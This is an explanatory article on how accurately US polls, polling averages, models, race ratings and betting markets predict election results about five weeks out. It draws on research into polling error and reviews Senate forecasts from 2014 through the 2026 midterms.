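# How well polls and forecasts made five weeks before a US election predict the result

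## What is forecast five weeks before a US election, and from what information?

An election forecast estimates who will win a contest, by how much, or which party will control a legislature. Most US forecasts cover the presidency, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Five weeks before Election Day, voters can consult opinion polls, polling averages, statistical models, ratings by professional analysts and betting-market prices. These sources address somewhat different questions, and much of the argument over whether forecasters were right comes from confusing those questions.

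### What voters elect, and how many seats make a majority

Federal elections are held every two years, on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November. Representatives serve for two years, senators for six and the president for four, so every federal election fills all 435 House seats and about a third of the Senate's 100, and every second one also chooses a president. The elections in between are called midterms. The most recent was on November 3, 2026, according to USAFacts' *Midterm election definition*. That year had 35 Senate contests, so FiftyPlusOne, a polling and forecasting site, had 470 congressional races to forecast.

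A party needs 218 seats to control the House, and winning the presidency does not guarantee a comfortable margin there. In 2024 Donald Trump won the White House, but Michigan Public (2024) reported that his party lost a House seat and kept a majority of only 220 to 215.

To control the Senate, the president's party needs 50 seats and the other party needs 51, because the vice president breaks ties. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tied Senate* describes how this applied in January 2021, when the chamber was split 50-50. Republicans could expect to hold control while Mike Pence was vice president, and Democrats could expect to take it on January 20, once Kamala Harris was sworn in, without any seat changing party. In 2026 the vice president was a Republican, so Democrats needed 51 seats. By the count in Solid Purple's *Senate Forecast* (2026), they had 34 seats that were not on the ballot,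 so they had to win 17 of the 35 contests.

### Why a national lead is not a number of seats

Each seat in Congress goes to the winner in one state or district, so a party gains nothing from extra votes where it already wins. In the 2018 midterms, according to Atlantic Sentinel's *Divided Congress After Midterm Elections in America* (2018), Democrats took 53.4% of the House vote and 235 seats, a gain of 41. They also took 58.2% of the votes cast for the Senate, but Republicans gained two seats there. The Senate total is a poor guide to opinion, since only some states vote in any one year, and in California that year both candidates on the November ballot were Democrats. A presidential candidate can also win the most votes nationally and lose, as Hillary Clinton did in 2016, because the Electoral College allots its votes state by state.

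Forecasters measure how much more Republican or Democratic each place is than the country as a whole. Silver Bulletin, the site of the forecaster Nate Silver, put the partisan lean of Texas in 2026 at about 11 points Republican. Suppose the national environment, the lean of the whole country in that election, favours Democrats by 8 points. An ordinary Democrat would then lose Texas by about 3. A Democrat who leads there by 2 is running 13 points ahead of the state's lean, with 8 of those points coming from the national environment and 5 from something particular to the race.

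A national swing flips only the seats whose lean is smaller than the swing, and the number of such seats depends on where the district lines run. Before the 2026 election both parties had redrawn maps in their favour, which cut the number of competitive House seats (Barone, 2026, *What's Ahead If the Polls Are Right -- or Wrong*). This is one reason seat forecasts were cautious even though Democrats led by 8 or 9 points in national polls. In early October the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates congressional races, expected Democrats to finish with roughly 220 to 230 House seats, according to a news summary, *NPR Reports Democrats Gain Edge One Month Out From Midterm Elections* (2026).

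### The last nine weeks

In 2026 the five-week mark fell on September 29, and the period of 30 to 40 days before the election ran from September 24 to October 4. In other years the five-week mark falls between September 28 and October 4. Many well-known forecasts come earlier, around Labor Day, the holiday on the first Monday of September. For example, Bitecofer (2026) published a "final" midterm forecast in *Want to Know What Happens in November?* on September 8, eight weeks before the election. Because forecasts from early September are made eight or nine weeks before the election, their record should not count as evidence about forecasts made five weeks before.

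A few states hold their primaries as late as September, so their nominees are not certain until then. Five weeks before the election, the nominees are nearly always in place, though one may still drop out.

Polls also change which voters they report. Early in the year most pollsters report the answers of all registered voters. After Labor Day many switch to likely voters, using a likely-voter model, which is a rule for deciding which respondents will probably vote and how much each should count. That switch can move the numbers without anyone changing their mind. It has usually helped Republicans, but in 2026 Democrats did 1 to 2 points better among likely voters than among registered ones, by FiftyPlusOne's estimate. When Bitecofer wrote, Silver Bulletin's national average had Democrats ahead by 6.6 points, or 7.6 after an adjustment to likely voters. Sellers (2026), in *30 Days Out From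 the Midterms*, reported that the same site's average was about 9 by early October. Marks (2026), in *A predictable cycle with no surprises (yet)*, attributed part of the September rise to the switch to likely voters and, less certainly, part to petrol prices and to voters starting to pay attention.

Some people have already voted five weeks before the election. *A Range of Possibilities* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, who pointed out on September 29 that plenty of people were already voting. Six days later, early or mail voting was under way in 43 states, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in *Four Ways the Midterm Elections Could Go* (Political Wire, 2026). News that breaks in late October cannot change votes already cast, but most ballots are still to come at the five-week mark.

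### Five kinds of prediction

Forecasts are built from individual polls. A poll estimates how people would vote if they had to do so now, and the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, insists in *Polling Accuracy* that this makes it an estimate and not a prediction. In state and district polls, pollsters ask about named candidates. For the generic ballot, they ask people nationwide which party's candidate they would support for the House. The generic ballot is the main gauge of the national political environment.

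Polling averages combine many polls of the same race. They usually give more weight to recent polls, larger polls and pollsters with better records, and many also correct for pollsters whose results consistently lean to one side. FiftyPlusOne, for example, shifts polls paid for by campaigns and partisan groups about 2 points towards the other party, because such polls have overstated support for their sponsors' side by about that much since 1998. Averaging removes much of the sampling noise in individual polls, but not errors that most pollsters share. Most House districts never get a public poll, so they have no average.

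Forecasters build models largely because of that gap. A model combines polls with fundamentals, which are predictors other than polls of the race, such as how the seat voted before, whether the incumbent is running, how much money the candidates have raised and how popular the president is. Silver Bulletin publishes three versions of its congressional model, one that relies as far as possible on polls, one that adds fundamentals, and one that also adds expert ratings. Such a model simulates thousands of elections to produce an expected margin for each race, a range of seats and each party's probability of winning the chamber. Polls and fundamentals can disagree, but *Polls and "fundamentals" basically agree about the blue wave* (Morris, 2026) compared them 30 days before the midterms and found that surprisingly good Democratic polls in Republican states were roughly what the fundamentals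 implied. G. Elliott Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, so he was also defending a forecast of his own.

Race ratings are the judgements of professional analysts, chiefly at the Cook Political Report, Sabato's Crystal Ball and Inside Elections, who sort contests from safe for one party through toss-up to safe for the other. Raters talk to campaigns and see private polls, so they know things about individual races that aren't in any public dataset. Silver Bulletin values the ratings for ranking races against one another but distrusts them on the national picture, because raters tend to assume a neutral year until late in the campaign. In early August 2026 the ratings implied a national Democratic lead of about 2 points, while Silver's own estimate was about 7. Five weeks before the election, Nathan Gonzales of Inside Elections partly conceded this point in Roll Call's *Confessions of a political handicapper*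 (2026). He called the projected Democratic gains of two to four Senate seats and two to 10 House seats modest, explained that polls of individual races were lagging behind national ones, and expected the ratings to move once the individual race polls did.

Market prices come from exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 59 cents, traders are treating the event as roughly 59% likely. *Betting on the Midterms* (Chinn, 2026) recorded Kalshi's figure for Democratic control of both chambers as 59% on September 17.

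*2026 Midterms*, by the independent forecaster johnbikis (2026), shows all five forms together for the Michigan Senate race. The readings date from one week before the election, but the forms are the same five weeks before.

| Kind of prediction | What it measures | Michigan Senate, October 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single poll | Voting intentions in one sample, on the days of the interviews | Democrat 47, Republican 46 |
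| Polling average | Voting intentions across many samples | Democrat ahead by 2.6 |
| Model forecast | The expected result on Election Day | Democrat ahead by 4.3 |
| Race ratings | Analysts' view of how safe the seat is | Toss-up (Cook), tilt Democratic (Inside Elections), lean Democratic (Sabato) |
| Market price | What traders will pay for a bet on the winner | 68% |

These five readings are not independent of one another. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, observed that model forecasts and market prices both depend, directly or indirectly, on polls and on knowledge of past polling errors. The model in the table also uses market prices as an input. FiftyPlusOne excludes market prices from its own model, reasoning that traders already look at the models. If the polls are wrong in one direction, the other four readings will probably be wrong in the same direction, though perhaps by less.

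### Snapshot and forecast

Polls and polling averages are snapshots of how people intend to vote today, while a forecast estimates the result on Election Day and has to allow for what may happen in between. FiftyPlusOne publishes both. In late July 2026, its snapshot showed Democrats ahead by 5 points, but it forecast an expected win by 6.7 points because the party out of the White House has usually gained ground over the rest of a midterm campaign. It then widened the range of possible results to allow for surprises in single races and for seats without polls.

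Race ratings are meant as forecasts, but a rater who changes a rating only after local polls move is producing something close to a snapshot of current opinion. Market prices are forecasts because the contracts pay out according to the election result.

### How to measure a miss

The margin is the leading candidate's share minus the opponent's. If a poll has candidate A ahead of candidate B by 48% to 44%, and A loses the election by 47% to 49%, the poll overstated A's share by 1 point and understated B's by 5, an average error of 3 points. The poll showed A leading by 4 points, but A lost by 2, so the error on the margin was 6 points. The error on the margin is about double the typical error on one candidate's share, because each point of support that moves from A to B changes the margin by 2 points. Much of the error in this example could also come from the 8% of respondents who named neither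 candidate, if most of them chose B.

Published margins of error refer to one candidate's share. A candidate at 50% with a margin of error of 3 points probably has between 47% and 53%, but the margin on the lead is close to 6 points either way. That margin covers only random sampling error. AAPOR's rule of thumb is that the real potential for error is about twice the stated figure, which would be about 12 points on the lead in a single poll.

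Averages of such errors usually ignore direction, so that misses on opposite sides don't cancel out. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a poll that has the Democrat up by 2 points before the Democrat wins by 6, an error of 4 points, the same as for a poll with the Democrat up by 10. The average therefore doesn't show whether the polls missed in the same direction, which matters a great deal when forecasting control of a chamber.

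### Who wins, by how much, and who controls the chamber

Two days after the 2026 midterms, Political Wire's *Polling Experts Hail ‘Great Night’* (2026) relayed a Guardian report that polling experts were pleased because the polls had predicted the Democratic wave. According to the report, key polls missed the wave's scale in only a handful of Senate races, including Texas and New Hampshire. A week later, Morris's *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) described a clear failure. Generic-ballot polls in the last three weeks of the campaign had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, but the party was on course to win the national House vote by about 14. The two accounts are compatible because the first mostly concerns who won rather than the margin, which is Morris's subject.

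In a single race, too, picking the winner is different from estimating the margin accurately. If a poll shows a candidate ahead by 1 point and the candidate loses by 1, the poll has picked the wrong winner, but its error of 2 points is excellent for a poll. A poll that shows a candidate ahead by 20 points before a win by 10 has picked the right winner with an error five times as large. Counting correct calls therefore gives forecasters credit for races that are easy to call, which include most House races.

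Some forecasts give the probability that a party will win control of a chamber. On October 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Forecasters Favor Democrats to Win House and Senate* (2026), Silver gave Democrats a 71% chance of winning the Senate, FiftyPlusOne 72% and Decision Desk HQ, an election-data company, 54%. All three favoured the eventual winner, but FiftyPlusOne's middle estimate a few days earlier was 52 Democratic seats, and Democrats finished with 56. In the House, Cook's range of 220 to 230 seats correctly implied a Democratic majority but was well below the 258 or more seats that Democrats won, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

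Conversely, a forecaster can call nearly every race correctly and still not know which party will control the Senate. In one update of Solid Purple's Senate forecast, each party was the favourite in 16 of the 35 races and the other three were toss-ups. Adding those 16 to their 34 other seats gave Democrats 50, one short of a majority. Solid Purple put each party's chance of control at 50%.

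## How far do polls taken five weeks out miss the result?

Polls taken five weeks before an election usually miss the final margin by several points, and most of that error would remain even if the election were held the next day. The size of the error varies by office, and single polls miss by more than polling averages do. Researchers have a long record of national presidential polls, a shorter one of state polls, and almost none of House district polls.

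### National presidential polls since 1952

In presidential elections between 1944 and 2012, polls taken a year ahead missed the result by about 11 points on average, according to an analysis by Harry Enten cited in the Voter Study Group's *A More Decisive Electorate May Be Making Early Polls Better*.

Erikson and Wlezien, in *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, used close to 2,000 national polls from the elections of 1952 to 2008 to measure how well polls predicted the result on each day before the vote. Most campaigns have too few polls to track opinion daily, so for each day, such as 35 days before the vote, they compared the polls from every election year with the eventual results. Their chart, published by the political scientist John Sides, shows that polls accounted for almost none of the variation in results 300 days before the election. That share rose sharply during the primaries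 and again over the last three months, so polls are still becoming more informative at the five-week mark.

Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien, in *Election Forecasting*, used the same method to find out how early a poll can be and still do nearly as well as the last ones. In presidential elections from 1952 to 2012, polls from the day before the vote missed a candidate's share by 2.5 points on average. Polls taken 36 days before the vote missed by about 1.5 points more, even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval. The average miss at five weeks was therefore somewhat more than 4 points on a candidate's share, or more than 8 on the margin, compared with 5 on the margin for the last day's polls. By this measure, if the country had voted when the five-week polls were taken, at most about three fifths of their error would have remained.

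Much of the other two fifths seems to have been predictable, because large leads tend to shrink. In a hypothetical case from Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson's *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*, leads on a certain day usually shrink by a fifth by the election, so a forecaster who knows this would read a 10-point lead as 8. Jennings and colleagues estimated how much leads shrank from each day of the campaign and measured the error that remained after adjusting for this. From 48 days before the election onwards, that error was no longer clearly larger than on the last day.

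That finding probably makes September polls look slightly more accurate than they are. The data cover only 16 presidential elections, so a modest improvement during October could easily go undetected. The researchers also filled in days without polls by interpolating between the polls before and after, but a forecaster working on one of those days wouldn't have the later poll.

Polls for legislative elections lose less accuracy further from the vote than presidential polls do. By the same test, legislative polls across 30 countries were only about half a point worse on a party's share 39 days before the vote than at the end. Presidential polls were that much worse just 18 days before the vote. Jennings and colleagues attribute the difference to party loyalties, which change slowly. The error in national polls for the US House can still fall in the last two weeks. In 2016 the seven-day average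 missed the parties' shares by 2.2 points 12 days before the election and by 1.5 the day before.

### State polls a month before the vote

*How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (Branstetter, Chian and colleagues, 2024) measures forecast error in presidential swing states close to five weeks before the election. Its model, fitted to monthly averages of state polls, treats voting intentions somewhat like an infection that undecided voters catch from committed ones. The basic version uses no economic data, and it uses expert ratings only to help decide which safe states to group together, so its record in swing states mostly reflects the polls. The October forecasts used only polls that ended at least 31 days before the election.

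Those forecasts missed the swing-state margin by an average of 2.2 points in both 2004 and 2012, 4.3 in 2020, 5.4 in 2016 and 6.4 in 2008. The five-year mean is 4.1 points. Errors were smaller in the three years when an incumbent was running, but five elections are too few to establish a pattern, and Michigan and Nevada account for much of the 2008 figure. FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site that adjusted polls in many ways, did about 1.2 points better in swing states in 2020, so better handling of the polls evidently removes some of the error, but not most of it.

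An average miss of 4 points is about half the average for national polls from 1952 to 2012. This is probably partly because Branstetter and colleagues averaged a month of polling at a time, which removes much of the noise in single polls. Swing states are also close by definition, so few candidates there have large leads that can shrink.

The best evidence on timing in state races comes from *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues. They took 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of 314 races for president, senator and governor between 2004 and 2012, and plotted the error against the days remaining. Early polls did worse, but polls taken one month before the election were almost as accurate as polls taken one week before. This suggests that almost all of the error in a state poll taken five weeks out would remain even if the state voted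 that day.

This seems to conflict with the three fifths for national polls, but single state polls are so noisy that they can hide a fair amount of real movement. Suppose a poll's lead is typically wrong by 7 points even on the last day, and opinion typically moves another 2 points in a direction unrelated to that error. Because the two often offset each other, the typical error rises only to about 7.3. For a polling average that is typically wrong by 4 points, the same movement raises the error to about 4.5, a proportionally larger increase. The flat line for single polls therefore suggests that the last month brought no large, general shift towards the result, but it doesn't prove that opinion stood still.

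Forecasts for the 2018 Senate races showed a similar pattern. In *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection*, Volkening, Linder and colleagues (2020) ran an earlier version of the infection model at various dates and found that its forecasts were stable from early August onwards. However, this result covers only one election year, and stable forecasts can still be wrong.

### How much the final polls still miss

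Final polls should have the smallest errors, because voters have little time left to change their minds. According to Morris, averages of polls from the last three weeks have typically missed by about 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. In 2026 the miss was 3.5 points, the fourth-largest in the series, after 2020, 1998 and 2016.

These appear to be net figures for a whole election year. They combine the generic ballot with races for the Senate, the House and governor, so an overestimate of the Democrat in one race offsets an underestimate in another. The 2.8 points are therefore closer to the error shared across races than to the error in a single race. The forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium reported a similar figure in *Triage and Refocus*, with a median across-the-board error of 3 points in past midterms and a maximum of about 5.

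Single polls do considerably worse. For their main analysis, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues collected 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state races between 1998 and 2014. The root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large misses more weight, was 3.5 points on a candidate's share of the two-party vote, or 7 points on the margin. Random sampling alone would produce about half that error, which agrees with AAPOR's rule of thumb.

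Doubling the stated margin is handy but crude. A reader commenting on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, objected that sources of error other than sampling don't shrink as the sample grows. A poll of 800 people has a stated margin of about 3.5 points, and a poll of 3,200 has about 1.75. Doubling both would make the larger poll look twice as trustworthy, even if both missed the same kinds of voter. Gelman, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, agreed that the factor of two was a convenient summary of its findings and that using it as a general rule was "problematic".

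### Four sources of error

The gap between a poll's lead and the final margin is the sum of four things:

- sampling noise, which comes from the luck of who ended up in the sample;
- shared error, which affects polls of many races in the same direction;
- race-specific error, which affects most polls of one race but not those elsewhere;
- drift, the real change in voting intentions after the interviews.

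A candidate might lead by 6 points in a poll and go on to win by 1, an error of 5 points. The sample might have favoured the candidate by 2 points by chance, while polls across the country overstated the candidate's party by 2 and polls in this state overstated the candidate by another 2. The race would then have been tied on the day of the poll, and the candidate would have gained a point afterwards. Averaging a hundred such polls would remove almost all the sampling noise, but the average would still show a lead of 4, which is 3 points above the final margin.

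Averaging polls works well against sampling noise. For a random sample of 800, the standard error of the lead is about 3.5 points. Averaging four such polls halves it, and averaging 16 brings it below 1 point, because the error falls with the square root of the number of polls. Averaging also helps when pollsters' methods lean in different directions, provided that the polls come from different firms, since averaging polls from one firm doesn't remove that firm's lean.

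Averaging more polls does not remove an error that they all share. To test for such errors, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared the average of the polls in each race with averages of simulated random polls of the same size. The real averages were much further from the election results, even after they doubled the variance of the simulated polls, so extra random scatter could not explain the gap. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the polls of a given Senate race shared an error of 2.1 points on a candidate's share, or 4.2 on the margin. They suggest that polls share errors because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups, correct for this in similar ways and make similar assumptions about turnout.

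That common error includes both error shared across races and error specific to each race, and researchers disagree somewhat about the balance. Polls tend to do well or badly by similar amounts across the country in each election, according to Strength In Numbers (2026), Morris's newsletter. AAPOR is more cautious, noting that states have not always had similar errors. In 2016, for example, national polls did well while many polls in battleground states missed. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found only moderate correlations, from 0.39 to 0.50, between the errors for two different offices in the same state and year. The 2026 Senate races had plenty of both kinds of error. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 races, by an average of 3.3 points, but the miss in Georgia was almost 10 points.

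**Drift** is hard to separate from the rest, because the true state of opinion becomes visible only once, on Election Day. If a poll three weeks earlier shows a different margin, either the poll was wrong or voters moved. Many studies use only the last few polls and assume that nobody moved, while Shirani-Mehr and colleagues allowed for a steady trend. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, let opinion wander freely instead. Their model for a poll taken *t* days before the vote is

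expected poll result = opinion on day *t* + polling error in that race

In the model, opinion on election day equals the result, and opinion on each earlier day differs from the next day's by a small random step. The model estimates the size of these steps from the polls. If opinion in a race is volatile, an old poll provides little information about polling error, so the model gives it little weight.

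They applied this to presidential polls from 2004 to 2020 and Senate polls from 1992 to 2020. Earlier estimates of the common error were too large by about 10% for presidential races and 25% for Senate races, because some of the apparent polling error was voters changing their minds. Their own estimates stayed much the same whether they used the last 10 days of polls or the last 100. With the older methods, the choice of period could change which candidate's support the polls seemed to have overstated.

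So Shirani-Mehr and colleagues were too confident in ruling out changing attitudes as an explanation for errors in late polls, at least in Senate races. Most of the error that polls share remains after the correction. The correction is for polls taken close to the election, and attitudes have more time to change after a poll taken five weeks out.

Some drift happens without anyone switching sides. Around September 29, 2016, the Democratic-leaning site Daily Kos put the polling average at 43% to 40% in Nevada's Senate race and 44% to 42% in Pennsylvania's. That left 17% of respondents in Nevada and 14% in Pennsylvania who had named neither main candidate. When such voters choose, they can move a lead by several points. More September polls would have measured the undecided group more precisely, but reducing the error from drift requires newer polls.

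Averaging polls may also be losing some of its value. *Electoral predictors of polling errors*, an analysis of 9,298 polls in 367 Senate elections from 1990 to 2022, reports a trend towards smaller but more uniform errors. If the polls of a race increasingly miss by the same amount, averaging them cancels less of the error, and their agreement can make a lead look safer than it is.

### President, Senate, governor and House

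Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polling error differs clearly by office. The figures below are for polls from the last three weeks before the election, doubled to give the error in the margin.

| State races, 1998–2014 | President | Senate | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of races | 179 | 241 | 188 |
| Number of polls | 1,496 | 1,646 | 1,079 |
| Typical error of one poll, in points | 5.0 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
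| Error expected from random sampling alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Average error common to the polls of a race | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Polls whose 95% interval contained the result | 88% | 73% | 74% |

The common error, which averaging can't remove, was nearly twice as large in races for senator and governor as in presidential ones.

The table compares single polls, so the gap between offices must mean that something makes Senate and governor's races harder to poll. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that turnout is easier to predict in presidential elections and that pollsters may invest more in work that gets more attention. Branstetter and colleagues also did best in presidential races and worst in governor's races, and they give the shortage of polls as one reason. That shortage doesn't explain the gap in the table, because a single poll doesn't become less accurate when few others exist.

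Sparse polling adds to the error. An average of only two or three polls retains much of the sampling noise, along with the lean of the firms that happened to poll the state. It may also have to include polls from August, which leaves more time for opinion to change. Daily Kos explained in 2016 that most pollsters avoid Indiana because state law bans automated-caller surveys and live interviews cost much more. In Nevada's one-sided 2014 race for governor, polls were rare, turnout was among the lowest in the country, and the polls greatly understated the Republican's margin.

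The presidential advantage may have faded since those data ended. Before the 2014 midterms, the Princeton Election Consortium's *Senate horserace update* reported that across-the-board errors were five times as large in midterms as in presidential years. Two of the three largest misses in Morris's series have since come in presidential years, 2016 and 2020. In 2026, polls missed by an average of 3.3 points in House and Senate races and 3.2 points in races for governor, while generic-ballot polls missed by about 5 points.

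The House figure covers only districts with polls. Most districts have none, so there is no polling error to measure five weeks out. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues left House races out because the few that get polled are not typical of the rest.

### How often the leader wins

In a 2014 article for the Center for Politics, Sean Trende counted how often the polling leader won in Senate elections from 1998 to 2012, using averages of up to three polls. The count covers only the last three weeks before the election, so it probably overstates how safe a lead is at five weeks. Candidates who led by 2 points 19 to 21 days before the election won about 65% of the time, and those who led by 5 points won about 90% of the time. Over the whole third week before the election, 25 of the 29 candidates who led by 5 points won, or 86%.

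With only 29 candidates, the record would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 94% even if their races were independent, and shared error means that they weren't fully independent. The count also stops before the large polling misses of 2016 and 2020. With two more weeks to go, a 5-point lead is probably only slightly less safe, because the accuracy of state polls changed little over the last month in Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' data.

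A candidate's level of support matters as well as the lead. In Trende's data, only one incumbent senator who rose above 50% in any polling average during the last three weeks lost. Incumbents at 48% or 49% rarely lost, those at 46% or 47% were in toss-ups, and those with less support were likely to lose. Trende acknowledged that low support might predict defeat only because such incumbents were usually behind. Still, a lead of 50% to 45% leaves the opponent far fewer undecided voters to win over than a lead of 43% to 38%, and five weeks out, many Senate races look more like the second.

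## How have Senate forecasts made five weeks out turned out?

Five weeks before the 2026 election, the main forecasting models favoured the party that went on to win control of the Senate, but forecasters expected too few Democratic seats. Forecasts in earlier years went wrong in other ways.

The table compares forecasts made about five weeks before Senate elections since 2010 with the results. The nearest forecasts for 2014 are from about two weeks earlier. Democratic seats include those held by independents who caucus with the party, and cells are blank where there is no dated forecast.

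| Election | Date of forecast | Forecaster | Chance of Democratic control | Expected Democratic seats | Democratic seats won (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | | | | | 53 (−6) |
| 2012 | | | | | 55 (+2) |
| 2014 | Mid-September | Wang | 70% or more | | 46 (−9) |
| 2014 | Mid-September | Silver | A little under half | | 46 (−9) |
| 2016 | | | | | 48 (+2) |
| 2018 | | | | | 47 (−2) |
| 2020 | | | | | 50 (+3) |
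| 2022 | Late September | FiveThirtyEight | About two in three | | 51 (+1) |
| 2024 | | | | | 47 (−4) |
| 2026 | September 29 | Inside Elections | | 49 to 51 | 56 (+9) |
| 2026 | September 29 | FiftyPlusOne | | 52 | 56 (+9) |
| 2026 | October 3 | FiftyPlusOne | 72% | | 56 (+9) |
| 2026 | October 3 | Silver | 71% | | 56 (+9) |
| 2026 | October 3 | Decision Desk HQ | 54% | | 56 (+9) |

As a crude benchmark, the last column shows how far off a forecast of no net change would have been in each election. That forecast would have missed by about 4 seats on average, and by 9 in both 2014 and 2026. FiftyPlusOne's estimate of 52 also missed by 4, but predicting no change would have missed by much more that year.

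### 2014: polls alone, or polls with fundamentals

In September 2014 Democrats held 55 seats, and two well-known forecasters disagreed about whether they would keep their majority. In the middle of the month, Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who ran the Princeton Election Consortium, gave Democrats a 70% or better chance of keeping it. Nate Silver, then at FiveThirtyEight, considered Republicans slight favourites.

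Wang and Silver used much the same polls. Wang took the median of the recent polls in each state, turned it into a chance of winning that state, and combined the states into a distribution of seats. Silver also averaged the polls but added fundamentals. Many of the contested seats were in states that usually voted Republican, so the fundamentals shifted Silver's forecast towards Republicans.

Wang objected that people who tell a pollster how they will vote have already taken account of the president's record and their own party loyalties, so a model that adds fundamentals may count these influences twice. He could also point to 2012, when his polls-only method correctly called the Senate races in Montana and North Dakota for Democrats and Silver's model did not. The counterargument is that many voters are still undecided in September, and those in a conservative state are more likely to end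 up voting for the Republican. Silver also thought that Wang's model left too little room for polling error.

The Kansas race added to the disagreement. The Democratic nominee withdrew in early September, which left the independent Greg Orman as the main opponent of Republican senator Pat Roberts. Orman led in the polls for much of the month. Wang treated an Orman win as helping the Democrats, although Orman had not promised to caucus with them.

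The polls moved towards Republicans in October, and by Election Day Wang's model favoured them too. Republicans gained nine seats and finished with 54. Roberts won by more than 10 points. In North Carolina the Democratic senator Kay Hagan, who had led in September, lost by less than 2 points.

The result is only weak evidence for Silver, because a Republican win does little to test a forecast that gave them a 55% chance. The evidence on fundamentals is also mixed. In 2012 the polls understated Democrats in some Republican states, so using fundamentals to shift the forecast towards Republicans made it worse. In 2014 the polls overstated Democrats, so the same kind of shift helped.

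### Maine in 2020

Susan Collins, a Republican senator from Maine, ran for a fifth term in 2020 against Sara Gideon, the Democratic speaker of the state's House. Polls that September had Gideon ahead by about 4 to 12 points. Nathan Gonzales of Inside Elections believed Collins was the underdog, and has since listed the race as one of his mistakes in a Roll Call article. Collins won 51.0% to 42.4%. Even the September polls closest to the result missed the margin by more than 10 points.

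Shared error explains part of this, since polls overstated Democrats across most of the country in 2020. But Joe Biden carried Maine by 9 points, only a few points less than presidential polls there had suggested. Pollsters were therefore reaching roughly the right mix of Biden and Trump voters, and most of the error was specific to the Senate race. Many people voted for both Biden and Collins. Her margin was almost 18 points better than Donald Trump's, and she was the only Senate candidate in 2016 or 2020 to win a state that her party's presidential nominee lost.

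Undecided voters probably contributed to the error. In several of the September polls, more than a tenth of respondents named neither Collins nor Gideon, and voters who had already elected Collins four times may have found it easy to choose her again. Fundamentals might not have corrected the forecast, because Maine's partisan lean counted against Collins even though her incumbency helped her.

Despite the miss in Maine, forecasts for the whole chamber were still fairly accurate. In its final forecast that year, The Economist gave Democrats an 80% chance of control and an average of 52.2 seats, with a 95% range of 47 to 58. They won 50, including two in Georgia runoffs in January, and took control with the vice president's vote.

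### 2022: the September forecast beat the final one

In late September 2022, FiveThirtyEight gave Democrats about a two-in-three chance of keeping the Senate. The polls then moved towards Republicans, and the site's final forecast gave them a 59% chance of winning it. Democrats kept the Senate and gained a seat, for a total of 51.

In Pennsylvania, the Democrat, John Fetterman, led Mehmet Oz by several points in September. By Election Day the polling average showed a tie, and Fetterman won by 4.9 points. Morris recounts that RealClearPolitics, a site that averages polls, was further off. It adjusted its averages for the errors of the previous three elections, which turned the tie into a 2.2-point lead for Oz. Its final map gave Republicans 53 seats, but they won 49.

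Opinion may have swung to Republicans in October and then back. Or the polls may have moved more than opinion did, which some analysts blamed on a run of late polls from Republican-leaning firms. Either way, 2022 doesn't establish that forecasters should stop updating in September. In both 2014 and 2026, the later forecasts gave the eventual winner a higher chance than the earlier ones had.

### How the 2026 forecasts developed

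At the start of 2026, few analysts thought Democrats could win the Senate. Democrats held 47 seats and needed a net gain of four, and most raters considered only two Republican seats highly competitive.

By August, the models' forecasts for control of the Senate were close to even. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026), published on August 3, gave Democrats a 55% chance of control and a median of 51 seats. Silver's figure on August 24 was 56.8%, according to Newsweek's *Nate Silver Outlines Which Races Could Decide Control of Senate* (2026). The professional raters shifted more slowly. On September 2, Kondik wrote in *The Senate* (2026) that Sabato's Crystal Ball thought Republicans probably still had a slight edge, but that this view had become harder to defend over the summer. The Crystal Ball then rated five races as toss-ups, including Texas, which it had moved to that category just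 a week earlier.

Four weeks later Inside Elections projected a Democratic gain of two to four seats, so Democrats would have won a majority only at the top of its range. FiftyPlusOne's median was 52. The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, whom Goddard quoted on September 29, thought Republicans could still hope to keep control with 50 or perhaps 51 seats. He called the upper end of the Democratic range "just silly looking at this point", but added that it could still happen.

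An estimate of 52 may seem low, because Democrats went on to lead in more Republican seats than that figure implies. The forecast for October 16 shows how the numbers fit together. Whaley (2026), in *The 3-Point Problem in Nate Silver's 16 October Senate Midterms Forecast*, lists Silver's chances state by state. Democrats were the favourites in seven Republican-held seats:

- North Carolina, 96%
- Ohio, 74%
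- Maine, 72%
- Texas, 71%
- Alaska, 63%
- Iowa, 58%
- Kansas, 51%

If every favourite had won, Democrats would have held 54 seats, but their chances in the seven races add up to only 4.9 expected gains. They could also have won other Republican seats or lost some of their own, most likely Michigan, where Silver gave them an 81% chance of winning. His simulations averaged 52 Democratic seats. If the seven races had been independent, Democrats would have had only about a 7% chance of winning them all, but the real chance was higher because close races tend to go the same way.

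Whaley argued that this majority depended on leads of about 3 points. If the polls were overstating Democrats by that much, as they had in 2020 and 2024, the party would finish with exactly 50 seats and Republicans would keep control. The arithmetic was correct, and FiftyPlusOne published a similar calculation at the end of October. But most Senate polls understated Democrats, some by far more than 3 points.

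The expected number of seats barely changed over the last five weeks. FiftyPlusOne's median was 52 in late September, and Silver's average was also 52 in mid-October. In *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*, Morris and Marriner (2026) converted the raters' final labels into seats on Election Day and again got a median of 52.

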